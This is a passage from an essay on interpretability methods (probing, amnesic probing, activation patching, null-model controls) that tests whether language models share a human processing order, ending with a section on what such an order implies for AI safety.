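If both results stand, "human-like" means something different in each. For BERT, it means that linguists' categories become readable in roughly the order a theory predicts. For GPT-2 XL, it means that later layers resemble later brain activity. The second match has no linguistic labels, so we can't conclude from it that a particular layer handles grammar or meaning. Goldstein and colleagues describe linking the brain's sequence to interpretable linguistic steps as a critical question for future research.

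A match is also easier to find when there are several human orders to choose from. For sounds, word forms, grammar and meaning, a researcher could cite the classical sequence, the same sequence with meaning before grammar (from the N400 and P600), or the top-down order that Gwilliams and colleagues found. If she accepts any of the three, an unrelated system that is equally likely to follow any of the 24 possible orders will match one of them 1 time in 8. On the assumptions used earlier, a match then raises the probability of shared computation from 0.2 to 0.64, compared with 0.84 if she had chosen one order beforehand. To choose one, she would have to specify whether her human standard is a person hearing single words or a person following a story.

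## Whether the order does any work inside the model

If a researcher uses probes, lenses or encoding models and finds that a model matches a human order she chose in advance, she has shown that information becomes readable in the model in that order. The network may produce its output without some of that information, or may use it at a different layer. Only interventions can test whether and where the network uses the information, and whether each step causes the next, as it must if the model and humans share a computation.

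### Readable but unused

Suppose a network's last representation is two numbers, $h = (a, b)$, where $a$ records whether the subject of a sentence is plural and $b$ records the tense. The network's score for a plural verb is $3a$. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads the tense perfectly, but setting $b$ to zero doesn't change the score.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found much the same in trained networks. Two-layer transformers completed strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. The depth of a position is the number of brackets still open, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. In harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce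 accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced accuracy by about one point.

Depth may still have a role earlier in the network. Sharma and colleagues changed the vectors that determine where attention goes and found that the directions for depth and distance help to steer it. The model could therefore use this information before the second layer's attention step, and the information could remain readable afterwards. In that case, a researcher who assumed that the model uses the information at the layer where a probe reads it would place that use too late.

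*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. Some of the features a probe relied on also influenced the model's output. Removing these flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a general test of whether a model uses a property:

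1. Train a linear probe to read the property from a layer.
2. Remove the direction $w$ that the probe relies on: $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the cleaned representation and measure how much worse it predicts words.

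In the two-number example, $w = (0, 1)$ and the cleaned representation is $(a, 0)$. Removing a real property can mean removing hundreds of directions, which might damage the network whatever those directions contain. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained the word-prediction step, to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage.

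These are their results for the last layer of a 12-layer BERT, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

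Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words slightly better after researchers removed information about those boundaries. Its accuracy was so high in this test because it could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random information lowered it by about 0.3. Phrase boundaries therefore had at most a small influence on word prediction at this depth in the model, although BERT may have used them earlier.

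Elazar and colleagues then removed each property at every layer, which tests the pipeline of Tenney and colleagues by whether the model uses a property instead of whether a probe can read it. With the words visible, probes could read parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy. The pipeline places parts of speech early, but removing this information reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points.

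When the words were hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. This sequence starts with parts of speech, as the pipeline does, but puts entities before phrase boundaries. Probes could read the parts of speech of hidden words accurately only towards the last layers, so a probing study would have missed that the model uses them early.

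The late peak for visible words may arise partly because later layers can repair earlier removals. After the researchers removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower, so the network had recovered most of the information. Removal from higher layers lowered those probes' scores by 17 to 46 points. Layer 11 has only one layer after it, so removal there could do the most damage even if earlier layers use the property just as much. Repair does not explain the peak at layer 3 for hidden words.

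The removal method is also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two newer methods on three properties. For two of the properties, random removal hurt the model more than the original method did, which never happened with the newer methods. Someone should repeat the layer-by-layer analysis with a newer method before anyone replaces the old pipeline with a new one.

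### Patching

Removal tests whether the output needs a property. As Barez and colleagues explain, activation patching can test whether the information a probe has found is enough to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
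2. Choose the activity to copy, for example the output of one layer's MLP.
3. Run the Louvre prompt and save that activity.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the same activity with the saved version.
5. Measure how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
6. Repeat for the other layers.

If the score for "Paris" rises, the copied activity carries information about the landmark that affects the answer. The method cannot find components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as one that detects that the answer should be a place.

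Copying activity from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the activity is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the answer needs it. If an answer requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone won't bring the answer back, but corrupting A alone will break it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone will bring the answer back, but corrupting A alone won't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that real networks contain such backups, and cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A stage can therefore look much less important than it is.

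Patching can also mislead about order. Activity copied from layer 20 includes the effects of earlier layers, so if patching it restores the answer, the necessary information was present by layer 20, but layer 20 may not have computed it. Comparing patches at neighbouring points helps locate the computation. In the bracket networks, patching just before the second layer's attention restored essentially none of the lost accuracy and patching just after it restored all of it, which places the step in that attention layer.

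A researcher can test whether one stage (A) causes the next (B) with path patching, in which a change to A reaches only B. If A affects the output through B, patching that one path should change the output. Goldstein and colleagues and Raugel and colleagues ran no interventions of this kind on the sequences they found, so we don't know whether each stage in those sequences causes the next.

Explanations built from separate patches also assume that B's output has the same effect after A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this. They propose comparing four runs. Let $y$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a competing one, and let a prime mark a replaced output:

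$$\big[y(A',B') - y(A',B)\big] - \big[y(A,B') - y(A,B)\big].$$

If replacing B raises the score by 0.5 when A is intact but only by 0.2 when A has changed, then changing A alters B's effect by −0.3. Kadu and colleagues measured this difference in a well-studied GPT-2 mechanism that identifies who receives something in a sentence. Changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Measuring the two components separately was therefore adequate for that pair, though the researchers call the result exploratory.

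### A staged account of sentiment

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used patching to test whether early layers detect positive and negative words and middle layers then adjust for context such as negation or sarcasm. Hatua took pairs of sentences with contrasting sentiment and replaced GPT-2's activity on one sentence with its activity on the other, one layer at a time. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11.

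| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a sentiment word has a measurable effect | held |
| The effect is strongest in layers 0–3 | held, with a peak at layer 0 |
| The effect is concentrated at the word's own position | held in 2,000 pairs |
| Early effects are stable across contexts | held (variability 0.038 in layers 0–3, 0.356 in later ones) |
| Effects of context peak in layers 4–8 | failed; the peaks were in layers 0–2 and 11 |
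| Different kinds of context involve different layers | failed; 13 of 15 kinds reportedly shared nearly the same top three layers |
| Effects of context are spread over the layers | failed; layers 8–11 had 46% of the total, layers 4–7 had 39% and layers 0–3 had 15% |

The model roughly followed the predicted order, processing words before context, but the prediction about where it handles context was wrong. A probing study might have reported the same data as confirming a progression from simple to complex. Hatua had predicted particular layers, so the data could show that the account was wrong.

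The details are less reliable. Hatua describes 14 kinds of context in the data but 15 in the results. Hatua also reports that layers 9, 10 and 11 were the top three for 13 of the 15 kinds. That figure cannot be right if seven kinds had their strongest effect in layers 0 to 2, as Hatua also reports, and both results use the same measure. The last hypothesis appears in two opposite forms. The 46% figure is only a moderate concentration, since an even spread would give each group of four layers 33%.

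A more basic problem is that Hatua measured sentiment with a probe on GPT-2's last layer. The patches therefore show which layers affect the probe's output, but GPT-2 may not use the information the probe detects to predict the next word.

The position of the patch could also produce both patterns. If the probe reads the end of the sentence, a patch at an earlier word works only if later layers can still carry the change to the end, which favours early layers. A patch at the end of the sentence has more effect the closer its layer is to the probe, which favours late layers. Repeating the experiment using GPT-2's own word probabilities, and patching the same positions in every test, would show how much of the two-stage pattern remains.

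### Deleting and swapping layers

If every layer needed the result of the one before, deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours should ruin the output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried both on GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. However, deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia. Belrose and colleagues had likewise found that deleting any layer except the first made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text.

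Between the first and last layers, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations can happen in either order. A likely reason is that layers only add to the representation, so later layers still receive most of their usual input when one update is missing or late.

These results are strong evidence against a pipeline in which each layer is a separate, indispensable step, but much weaker evidence against a sequence of broad stages. If a 48-layer model had four equal stages, only 3 of the 47 possible swaps of neighbouring layers would move a layer into a different stage. Lad and colleagues propose four stages: joining word pieces into units, building features from context, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening the result. They say the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap. Moving whole blocks of layers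 would test the order of the stages more directly than swapping neighbours does.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much layers build on one another. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and compared the update $u_\ell$ that each later layer normally adds with the update $\bar{u}_\ell$ it added after the skip:

$$\frac{\|u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|}.$$

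Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although the effect on the model's prediction for the current word was just as large. The later layers apparently refine the same prediction largely independently of one another. This experiment used ten maths problems and measured the size of changes, not accuracy. For accuracy, Csordás and colleagues cite Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with no significant loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although the model did lose accuracy in maths.

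Raugel and colleagues also used Llama 3 models and included layers from both halves. If the layers in the second half barely depend on one another, they do not form a causal chain, even though they match successive moments of brain activity. Shared computation in the strict sense would then be more plausible for the first half than for the second.

Csordás and colleagues also compared maths problems of different difficulty and questions requiring different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. They found no increase in the depth at which layers influenced later processing as problems became harder or needed more steps. Smaller models they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer design does not rule out such an increase.

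### Whether resemblance to people has consequences

Researchers can also test whether a match matters by removing it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to keep predicting words while becoming worse at predicting fMRI recordings of people reading the same text. They added a component trained to predict the recordings and trained the rest of the network to make that prediction harder. They trained control models the same way, but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer corresponded to the text.

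The researchers compared the models on more than 200 linguistic tasks, and the controls did significantly better overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance on one set of recordings ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent on the other. Averaged across models, there was no significant difference in any individual area, such as syntax or semantics. Models trained to improve their brain predictions beat the controls in every setting, but did not always beat the original models.

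Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain-model alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. But their benchmark measures competence by training probes on each model's representations, so lower scores show that linguistic information became harder to read from those representations, not that the models used language worse. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model predicted words about as well as its control.

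The loss of linguistic information also has a simpler explanation than shared computation. Recordings of someone reading a story contain information about the story. A network trained so that its activations cannot predict those recordings has to discard some of that information, so probes for grammar and meaning may do worse even if the network and the brain work differently. The shuffled images do not control for this, because they carry no usable information about the text. The study measured brain-model alignment only at the last layer and with fMRI, so it bears on resemblance in general and not on order.

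Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, come closer to order. They compared 20 models with people on tasks such as naming capitals, classifying animals and judging arguments. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. Using the logit lens, they calculated at each layer

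$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{tempting}).$$

If $\Delta_\ell$ is −0.5, −2, −1 and 1.5 over four layers, the tempting answer leads in the first three. The "change of mind" measure is then 2, the tempting answer's largest lead before the correct answer overtakes it, and the "time to decision" is layer 4, from which the correct answer stays ahead. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting answer, although the change of mind measure did not follow this pattern for arguments or for questions about gender stereotypes.

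Hu and colleagues then tested whether such measures help predict people's accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. In many combinations of model, task and human measure, adding a measure of change across layers improved on predictions from a single layer, whether the final layer or a middle one. They also found that decisions can settle later on difficult questions. This is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues, because that study measured how layers influence one another, not when an answer becomes readable.

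The comparison with people concerns order only loosely. Hu and colleagues reduce the model's whole pass through its layers to a single number and say they do not link particular "time slices" of the model to moments in a person. A model and a person could therefore both struggle with Illinois while going through different steps. The model does move in a rough order from a tempting answer to a correct one, but the researchers took that order from psychological theories and did not match it to how people's responses unfold.

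A model can also get the answer right without that sequence. On questions about capitals with a tempting rival city, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model favoured the rival in its middle layers before switching to the capital, while the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, favoured the capital throughout. To test whether the OLMo model's early preference affects its answer about Illinois, a researcher could patch the middle layers, replacing the activity that favours Chicago with activity from a run in which Chicago has no lead, and check whether the final preference for Springfield changes.

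## Controls that make a claim of shared order informative

Interventions can show that a model uses a sequence of steps. To learn whether a match with people is informative, a researcher also needs to know how often the same analysis finds a match in systems that share no computation with people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test for this.

### A dead fish and a random network

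For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations. They asked it which emotion each person was feeling, as they later asked human participants. For each voxel (a small cube of tissue), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of $p < 0.001$, a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column appeared to respond.

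A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 will pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much more lenient thresholds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks by running the whole analysis on a system that cannot have the mechanism in question, to see whether the analysis still finds one. In a version of BERT with random weights, some measures of internal activity correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but not the result of a second analysis, in which a probe used the random network to predict the sentiment of reviews with better than chance accuracy.

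That probe could learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews, because even a random network represents "terrible" differently from "wonderful". Comparing a trained network with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in the words.

### The test

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with null models, which are comparison systems known to lack the property claimed. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$, such as probe accuracy or the layer-time correlation, and calculates it for the real network and for $B$ null models. The p-value is

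$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T \ge T_{\text{real}}}{1 + B}.$$

Suppose a model has a layer-time correlation of 0.85, and 4 of 99 null models reach 0.85 or more. Then $p = (1+4)/(1+99) = 0.05$. If none of them does, $p = 0.01$. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the p-value above zero, so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 null models, with which the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

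For layer-time studies, comparing the model with null networks is better than shuffling its layers, because the layers of a null network also build on one another and can drift in one direction. But the p-value from this comparison accounts only for variation between networks, not between listeners.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the test for sentiment and part of speech, comparing BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they did not significantly outperform probes of the random networks at any layer, although the later layers came closer. Probes for part of speech significantly outperformed those of the random networks only in the middle layers.

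The BERT pipeline puts parts of speech first, but in the second result the network's own contribution to identifying them is clearest in higher layers. So the order of two properties can depend on whether a study measures accuracy above chance or above a null model.

### Why random weights are a low bar

If a trained network beats one with random weights, that shows that training matters, which hardly anyone doubts. Untrained vision networks have a reversed order, so a trained network could beat them even if it had no order at all. Stricter null models keep more of the real network and remove only the property the claim is about.

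- **Partly trained checkpoints** are copies of the network saved during training, like those that showed how early DINOv3 developed its order. If an early copy already shows most of the order, the order cannot depend on abilities that the network acquires later.
- **Reinitialised blocks** are layers that the researcher resets to random weights while leaving the rest alone. In one experiment, the input representations of place names in a small Pythia model already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After random layers the figure was about 38%. The trained layers improved on the input slightly, and were clearly ahead of the random ones by the end of the network.
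- **Shuffled labels**, which also serve to calculate a probe's selectivity, leave the network intact and show how much structure the method finds when there is nothing to find.

Another suggested control, randomly rotating a layer's activity, would not help with most results on processing order. The usual linear regressions make the same predictions after a rotation, so the null model would always score the same as the real one.

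Even a strict null model fails to rule out some explanations. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Both would pass a comparison with any number of random networks. Only an intervention can distinguish them. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation based on B predicts 0.

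### L-PACT

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined several controls in one procedure, called L-PACT, and applied it to existing recordings and model activity. It requires four kinds of evidence:

1. **Prediction.** The model's activity must predict held-out recordings better than a simple baseline and better than every control.
2. **Relations.** The model must reproduce the pattern of similarities between one part of the brain and the others.
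3. **Removal.** Taking a property such as surprisal out of the model's activity must damage predictions of matching brain data more than other predictions.
4. **Reliability.** The model's score must be a reasonable fraction of the agreement between brain recordings.

A result has to pass all four and also hold across participants and recording sessions. The controls include random features with the same dimensions or the same slow drift, activity shifted in time, reversed context, shuffled words, and shuffled layer labels.

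Nothing passed. The table compares L-PACT with looser standards that look at one kind of evidence at a time.

| Evidence | Comparisons | Positive by a looser standard | Passed L-PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 414 | 196 beat the simple baseline | 0 |
| Relations | 2,304 | 1,224 had a positive similarity | 0 |
| Removal | 4,320 | 2,710 showed a drop in prediction | 0 |
| Reliability | 2,304 | 809 reached a quarter of the ceiling | 0 |

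Jia combined these into 146 final decisions and attributed the apparent match to the controls in every one. However, the looser standards are so loose that pure noise would make about half the comparisons in the first three rows positive, which is close to the observed result.

Jia also tested cases that ought to pass, because a procedure that rejects everything might be unable to detect anything. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four stages. A brain recording used in place of the model passed the relations test in the Brain Treebank dataset, where the comparison was between repeated sessions. It failed in recordings of nine people listening to a podcast, where the comparison was between people. A language model's failure on the podcast data therefore means little, since another human brain failed too.

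There are other reasons not to read the result as a refutation of the layer-time studies. Only 35 of the 414 prediction results correlated positively with the recordings to begin with, so in most cases there was little match for the controls to account for. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 decisions came from one MEG dataset. Jia also says the controls can remove real language-related signal.

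Comparing the model with the best of several controls is also a harsh test. If a model and eight controls have equally noisy, independent scores, the best control will on average score about 1.4 standard deviations above the controls' true level, and a model with a smaller real advantage will usually score below it. Jia reports that no result passed every test, even with other rules for combining the controls or with any one family of controls dropped.

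One of L-PACT's controls is directly relevant to processing order, although L-PACT did not measure it. The control shuffles the layer labels, which keeps all of the model's activity and scrambles only which layer it came from. It was among the controls that most often scored best. Where shuffled labels score as well as the real ones, the recordings contain no evidence that particular layers matter, so they can't support a claim about the layers' order.

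### Eight controls

Each control in this table excludes a different rival explanation of a matching order.

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Matched null models | The order comes from the architecture, or from information already in the input |
| Systems that lack the ability claimed | Any network with this design and training task would match |
| Contiguous held-out data | The regression exploits the similarity of neighbouring recordings |
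| Rival and reversed orders stated in advance | The analyst would have accepted a different order as human-like too |
| Order tested only where the task leaves it open | Every system that does the task must follow this order |
| Agreement between people as a ceiling | People have no common order, or the data are too noisy to show one |
| Equally capable models with a different order | Any model this capable would have the order |
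| Intervention | The information is readable in this order but the model does not use it |

A model that lacks an ability is most useful as a control when it lacks little else. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared text models with three models trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences. The protein models had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. This is good evidence that the training task alone does not produce the match with brain activity. But a protein model lacks everything to do with language, including knowledge of individual words. Aejection of a claim about grammar would need a model that has learned words but not grammar. A model that barely predicts brain activity also has no meaningful peak times to put in order.

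Holding out contiguous data means testing on whole passages or stories. In the study by Feghhi and colleagues, this reversed which layers looked most brain-like. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found a similar reversal in recordings of people listening to stories, for two of three ways of summarising the model's activity. Among 28 studies that used other datasets, they found only one with randomly chosen test data, so most of the field already applies this control. Of the eight studies they identified as using random test data, only one clearly said so.

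Few researchers have tested equally capable models with a different processing order. Merlin and Toneva came closest by training models to resemble the brain less, but they targeted the overall match rather than its timing. Researchers could use the same technique to penalise a network for making one property readable before another. If the altered network then did the task just as well, the task would not require the original order, and finding that order in both people and an ordinary model would be more surprising.

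Intervention matters even when a model's effort tracks a person's. In a study of seven tasks, de Varda and colleagues found that the number of words and word pieces a reasoning model writes before answering predicts how long people take, and they concluded that the model's reasoning closely resembles human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this conclusion assumes the correlations are causal. Harder problems could lengthen both the model's output and people's response times even if the model and people share no processing steps.

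### An illustration: does the model register harm before it judges intent?

The following hypothetical experiment would test the claim that "the model registers harm before it judges intent, as people do".

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose that people settle whether someone caused a bad event before they ask whether it was intentional, because intent is irrelevant if nobody caused the event. The task partly forces this order, so any competent system should share it. Cushman (2008) describes two processes, one of which starts from a harmful consequence and looks for whoever caused it. He found that judgements of blame depend on both harm and mental states, while judgements of wrongness depend mainly on mental states. People might therefore start from different information depending on the question.

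The neuroscientist Jean Decety holds that people judge intent first. According to the University of Chicago's *Moral evaluations of harm are instant and emotional, brain study shows*, his team found that viewers' brains responded differently to videos of intentional and accidental harm within 60 milliseconds. But someone got hurt in both kinds of video, so comparing them could not show when viewers registered harm. Visual differences between the videos might also explain such an early response.

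Gan, Lu and colleagues (2016) varied both intention and outcome in *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*. Their 27 participants read stories of successful harm, attempted harm, accidental harm and no harm while EEG recorded their brain activity. The stories always gave the intention before the outcome. The researchers also say they timed brain responses from the key words about intention, when readers had seen only a hint of the outcome. The study can show how the two kinds of information combine, but not which one people would process first if both arrived together.

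"Judges intent" is also ambiguous, because it can mean recognising intent or using it in a verdict. The review *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people doing a second, distracting task can still tell accidental harm from intentional harm, but judge the accidents more harshly than they otherwise would. Recognition and use are therefore separate events, and a researcher has to say which one she is timing. This design times recognition with probes and use with an intervention.

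Each story must reveal harm and intent at the same moment, and neither may depend on the other. One way is to let a single word settle both. For example, a machine has four buttons. The red and blue ones start it, and the other two do nothing. Tom believes that the red and green ones start it. He sees Sam's hand in the machine and presses a button. The last word of the story is the button's colour.

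| Last word | Sam is hurt | Tom expected Sam to be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| red | yes | yes |
| blue | yes | no |
| green | no | yes |
| yellow | no | no |

The colours change roles from story to story, so a colour's name alone doesn't indicate its role. Half the stories give Tom's beliefs before the facts about the buttons. A question about blame or wrongness comes at the start, and the model must give its rating immediately after the last word.

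**The human data.** People read the same stories during MEG. The researcher trains classifiers to read harm and intent from the recordings at each moment after the last word, testing them on kinds of story that were not in the training data. She does the same with probes at each layer of the model. For both properties she records the time $t$, or layer $\ell$, at which accuracy has risen halfway from chance to its maximum. She chooses this measure in advance, because other measures can give another order. The claim predicts that

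$$t_{\text{intent}} - t_{\text{harm}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_{\text{intent}} - \ell_{\text{harm}} > 0.$$

If people do not share an order, there is no human order for the model to match. With 24 participants, the researcher could require at least 18 to show harm first. That would happen about 1% of the time if each person were equally likely to show either order.

**The rivals.** She writes down the predictions before collecting any data:

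| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The claim | Harm comes first in people and in the model, whichever facts the story gives first |
| The order of the text | The model's order changes when the story gives Tom's beliefs first |
| Facts are easier to look up than beliefs | The model shows the same gap when the buttons only switch on a lamp |
| Decety's view | Intent comes first in people |
| Two processes, as in Cushman's account | Harm comes first for blame, and intent for wrongness |

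The lamp stories are probably the most important control. Working out what someone believes may take more steps than working out what is true, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If so, the model registers harm before intent only because it registers facts in general before beliefs.

A researcher can also simulate data from each explanation and check that her analysis identifies the explanation that produced it. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* did this with 20 vision models fitted to 4.5 million human judgements, and the best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced the data.

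Networks with random weights are a poor null model here, because they cannot work out what a button does, so their probes should stay at chance. They are still useful for checking the wording, since a probe that detects harm in a random network must be picking it up from the wording alone. A better null model is a partly trained checkpoint that correctly answers questions about the buttons and Tom's beliefs but blames him equally for accidents and deliberate harm. If this checkpoint shows the same order, the order does not depend on moral judgement.

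The p-value formula also works for the harmless stories. Suppose the gap between harm and intent is 5 layers, and the researcher writes 99 sets of stories about lamps, doorbells and other harmless devices. If 3 of the sets have a gap of at least 5 layers between fact and belief, $p = (1+3)/(1+99) = 0.04$.

The red and green stories differ in harm but not in what Tom expected. The researcher takes only the part of the model's activity that encodes harm in the red story, patches it into the green story one layer at a time, and checks whether the blame rating rises. At some depth the patch stops raising the rating, because the model has finished using that information. She then does the same for intent, using the red and blue stories. If the model uses harm before intent, the harm patches should stop working at an earlier layer than the intent patches. Random changes of the same size should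 have little effect at any layer.

Patching can also test whether one step affects the other. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people called a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one. If the model has a similar tendency, patching its representation of harm should also change the representation of intent that later probes detect.

**Results that would count against the claim.** Any of these would do so:

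- Fewer than 18 of the 24 people show harm first.
- The model shows intent first, or changes its order with the order of the text.
- The gap is no larger in the harm stories than in the harmless ones.
- The checkpoint that cannot excuse accidents shows the same order.
- Patching harm leaves the ratings unchanged, or keeps working as deep in the network as patching intent does.

The first result would mean that there is no established human order for the model to share. The third and fourth would leave the order intact but remove the reason to connect it with moral judgement. The last would show that the probes had found an order that the model does not follow when reaching its verdict.

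Matching the human order alone would be only modest evidence of shared computation, because two properties can come in only two orders and an unrelated system would match half the time. On the assumptions used earlier, a match would raise the probability of shared computation from 0.2 to 0.31. The test would be better if people turned out to have a more complicated pattern, such as processing harm first when judging blame and intent first when judging wrongness. A model would then have to match both orders, which an unrelated system whose orders for the two questions were independent would do a quarter of the time. A match would raise the probability to 0.47.

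## What a shared order could tell us about the safety of an AI system

Suppose a model passed the harm-and-intent test, and interventions confirmed that it uses harm before intent, as people do. Its developer might argue that the model will judge new cases as people would and is therefore safer to deploy. This argument moves in four steps from a shared order to shared representations, then to similar generalisation (similar behaviour in unfamiliar cases), then to similar values, and finally to safety.

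### Four steps from order to safety

A model can have human-like representations without processing information in a human-like order. BERT predicts brain activity about as well as other models without following the brain's timing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that vision networks of several designs also matched people's judgements well overall, but at very different depths. The last layer always matched best in convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, while the middle layers matched best in transformers trained on images with captions. *MAME* (2026) reports that people and vision models agree on high-level features of images but differ in low-level processing, so a network can reach a human-like representation even when its early processing is not human-like.

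The step from representations to generalisation has the best evidence, which the next part of this section describes.

A shared order is much weaker evidence of shared values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, call a shared way of representing the world a precursor to expressing common values. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist who watch the same experiment but can hardly discuss it because they divide up the world so differently. This is plausible, but people can represent the world in the same way without sharing values. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case can read a contract in the same order, agree on what every clause means and still want opposite rulings. Understanding people can also help someone harm them, since a fraudster needs an accurate idea of what his victim believes in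 order to deceive him.

Measuring similarity to the brain may also fail to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions of the networks' representations that best matched human fMRI recordings were the ones all the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Two networks could therefore differ greatly in their other dimensions and still score as equally similar to the brain. If the same is true of language models, such a score would be of little use for detecting a goal that one model has and another lacks.

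Even a model with human values might not be safe. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue for learning from the brain, but they point out that people wage wars, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They recommend copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, instead of the whole human mind.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the evidence weakens over four steps. Let $\delta_1$ be the amount by which a shared order raises the probability of shared representations, $\delta_2$ the amount by which shared representations raise the probability of similar generalisation, and so on. If each property affects only the next one, then

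$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{shared order}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{different order}) = \delta_1\,\delta_2\,\delta_3\,\delta_4.$$

If every $\delta$ were 0.5, a shared order would raise the probability of safety by about 6 percentage points. If $\delta_1$ were 0.1, with the others still at 0.5, the increase would be about 1 point. Nobody has measured these values, and the last two $\delta$s could be negative in some settings.

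On the same assumption, we learn nothing more about safety from the order once we know how the model generalises. Researchers can test generalisation directly by giving the model new cases, so they should usually do that instead of inferring it from the order. The order could add evidence only where direct tests are impossible, such as in situations that nobody can stage before the model is in use.

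### Human-like representations and robustness

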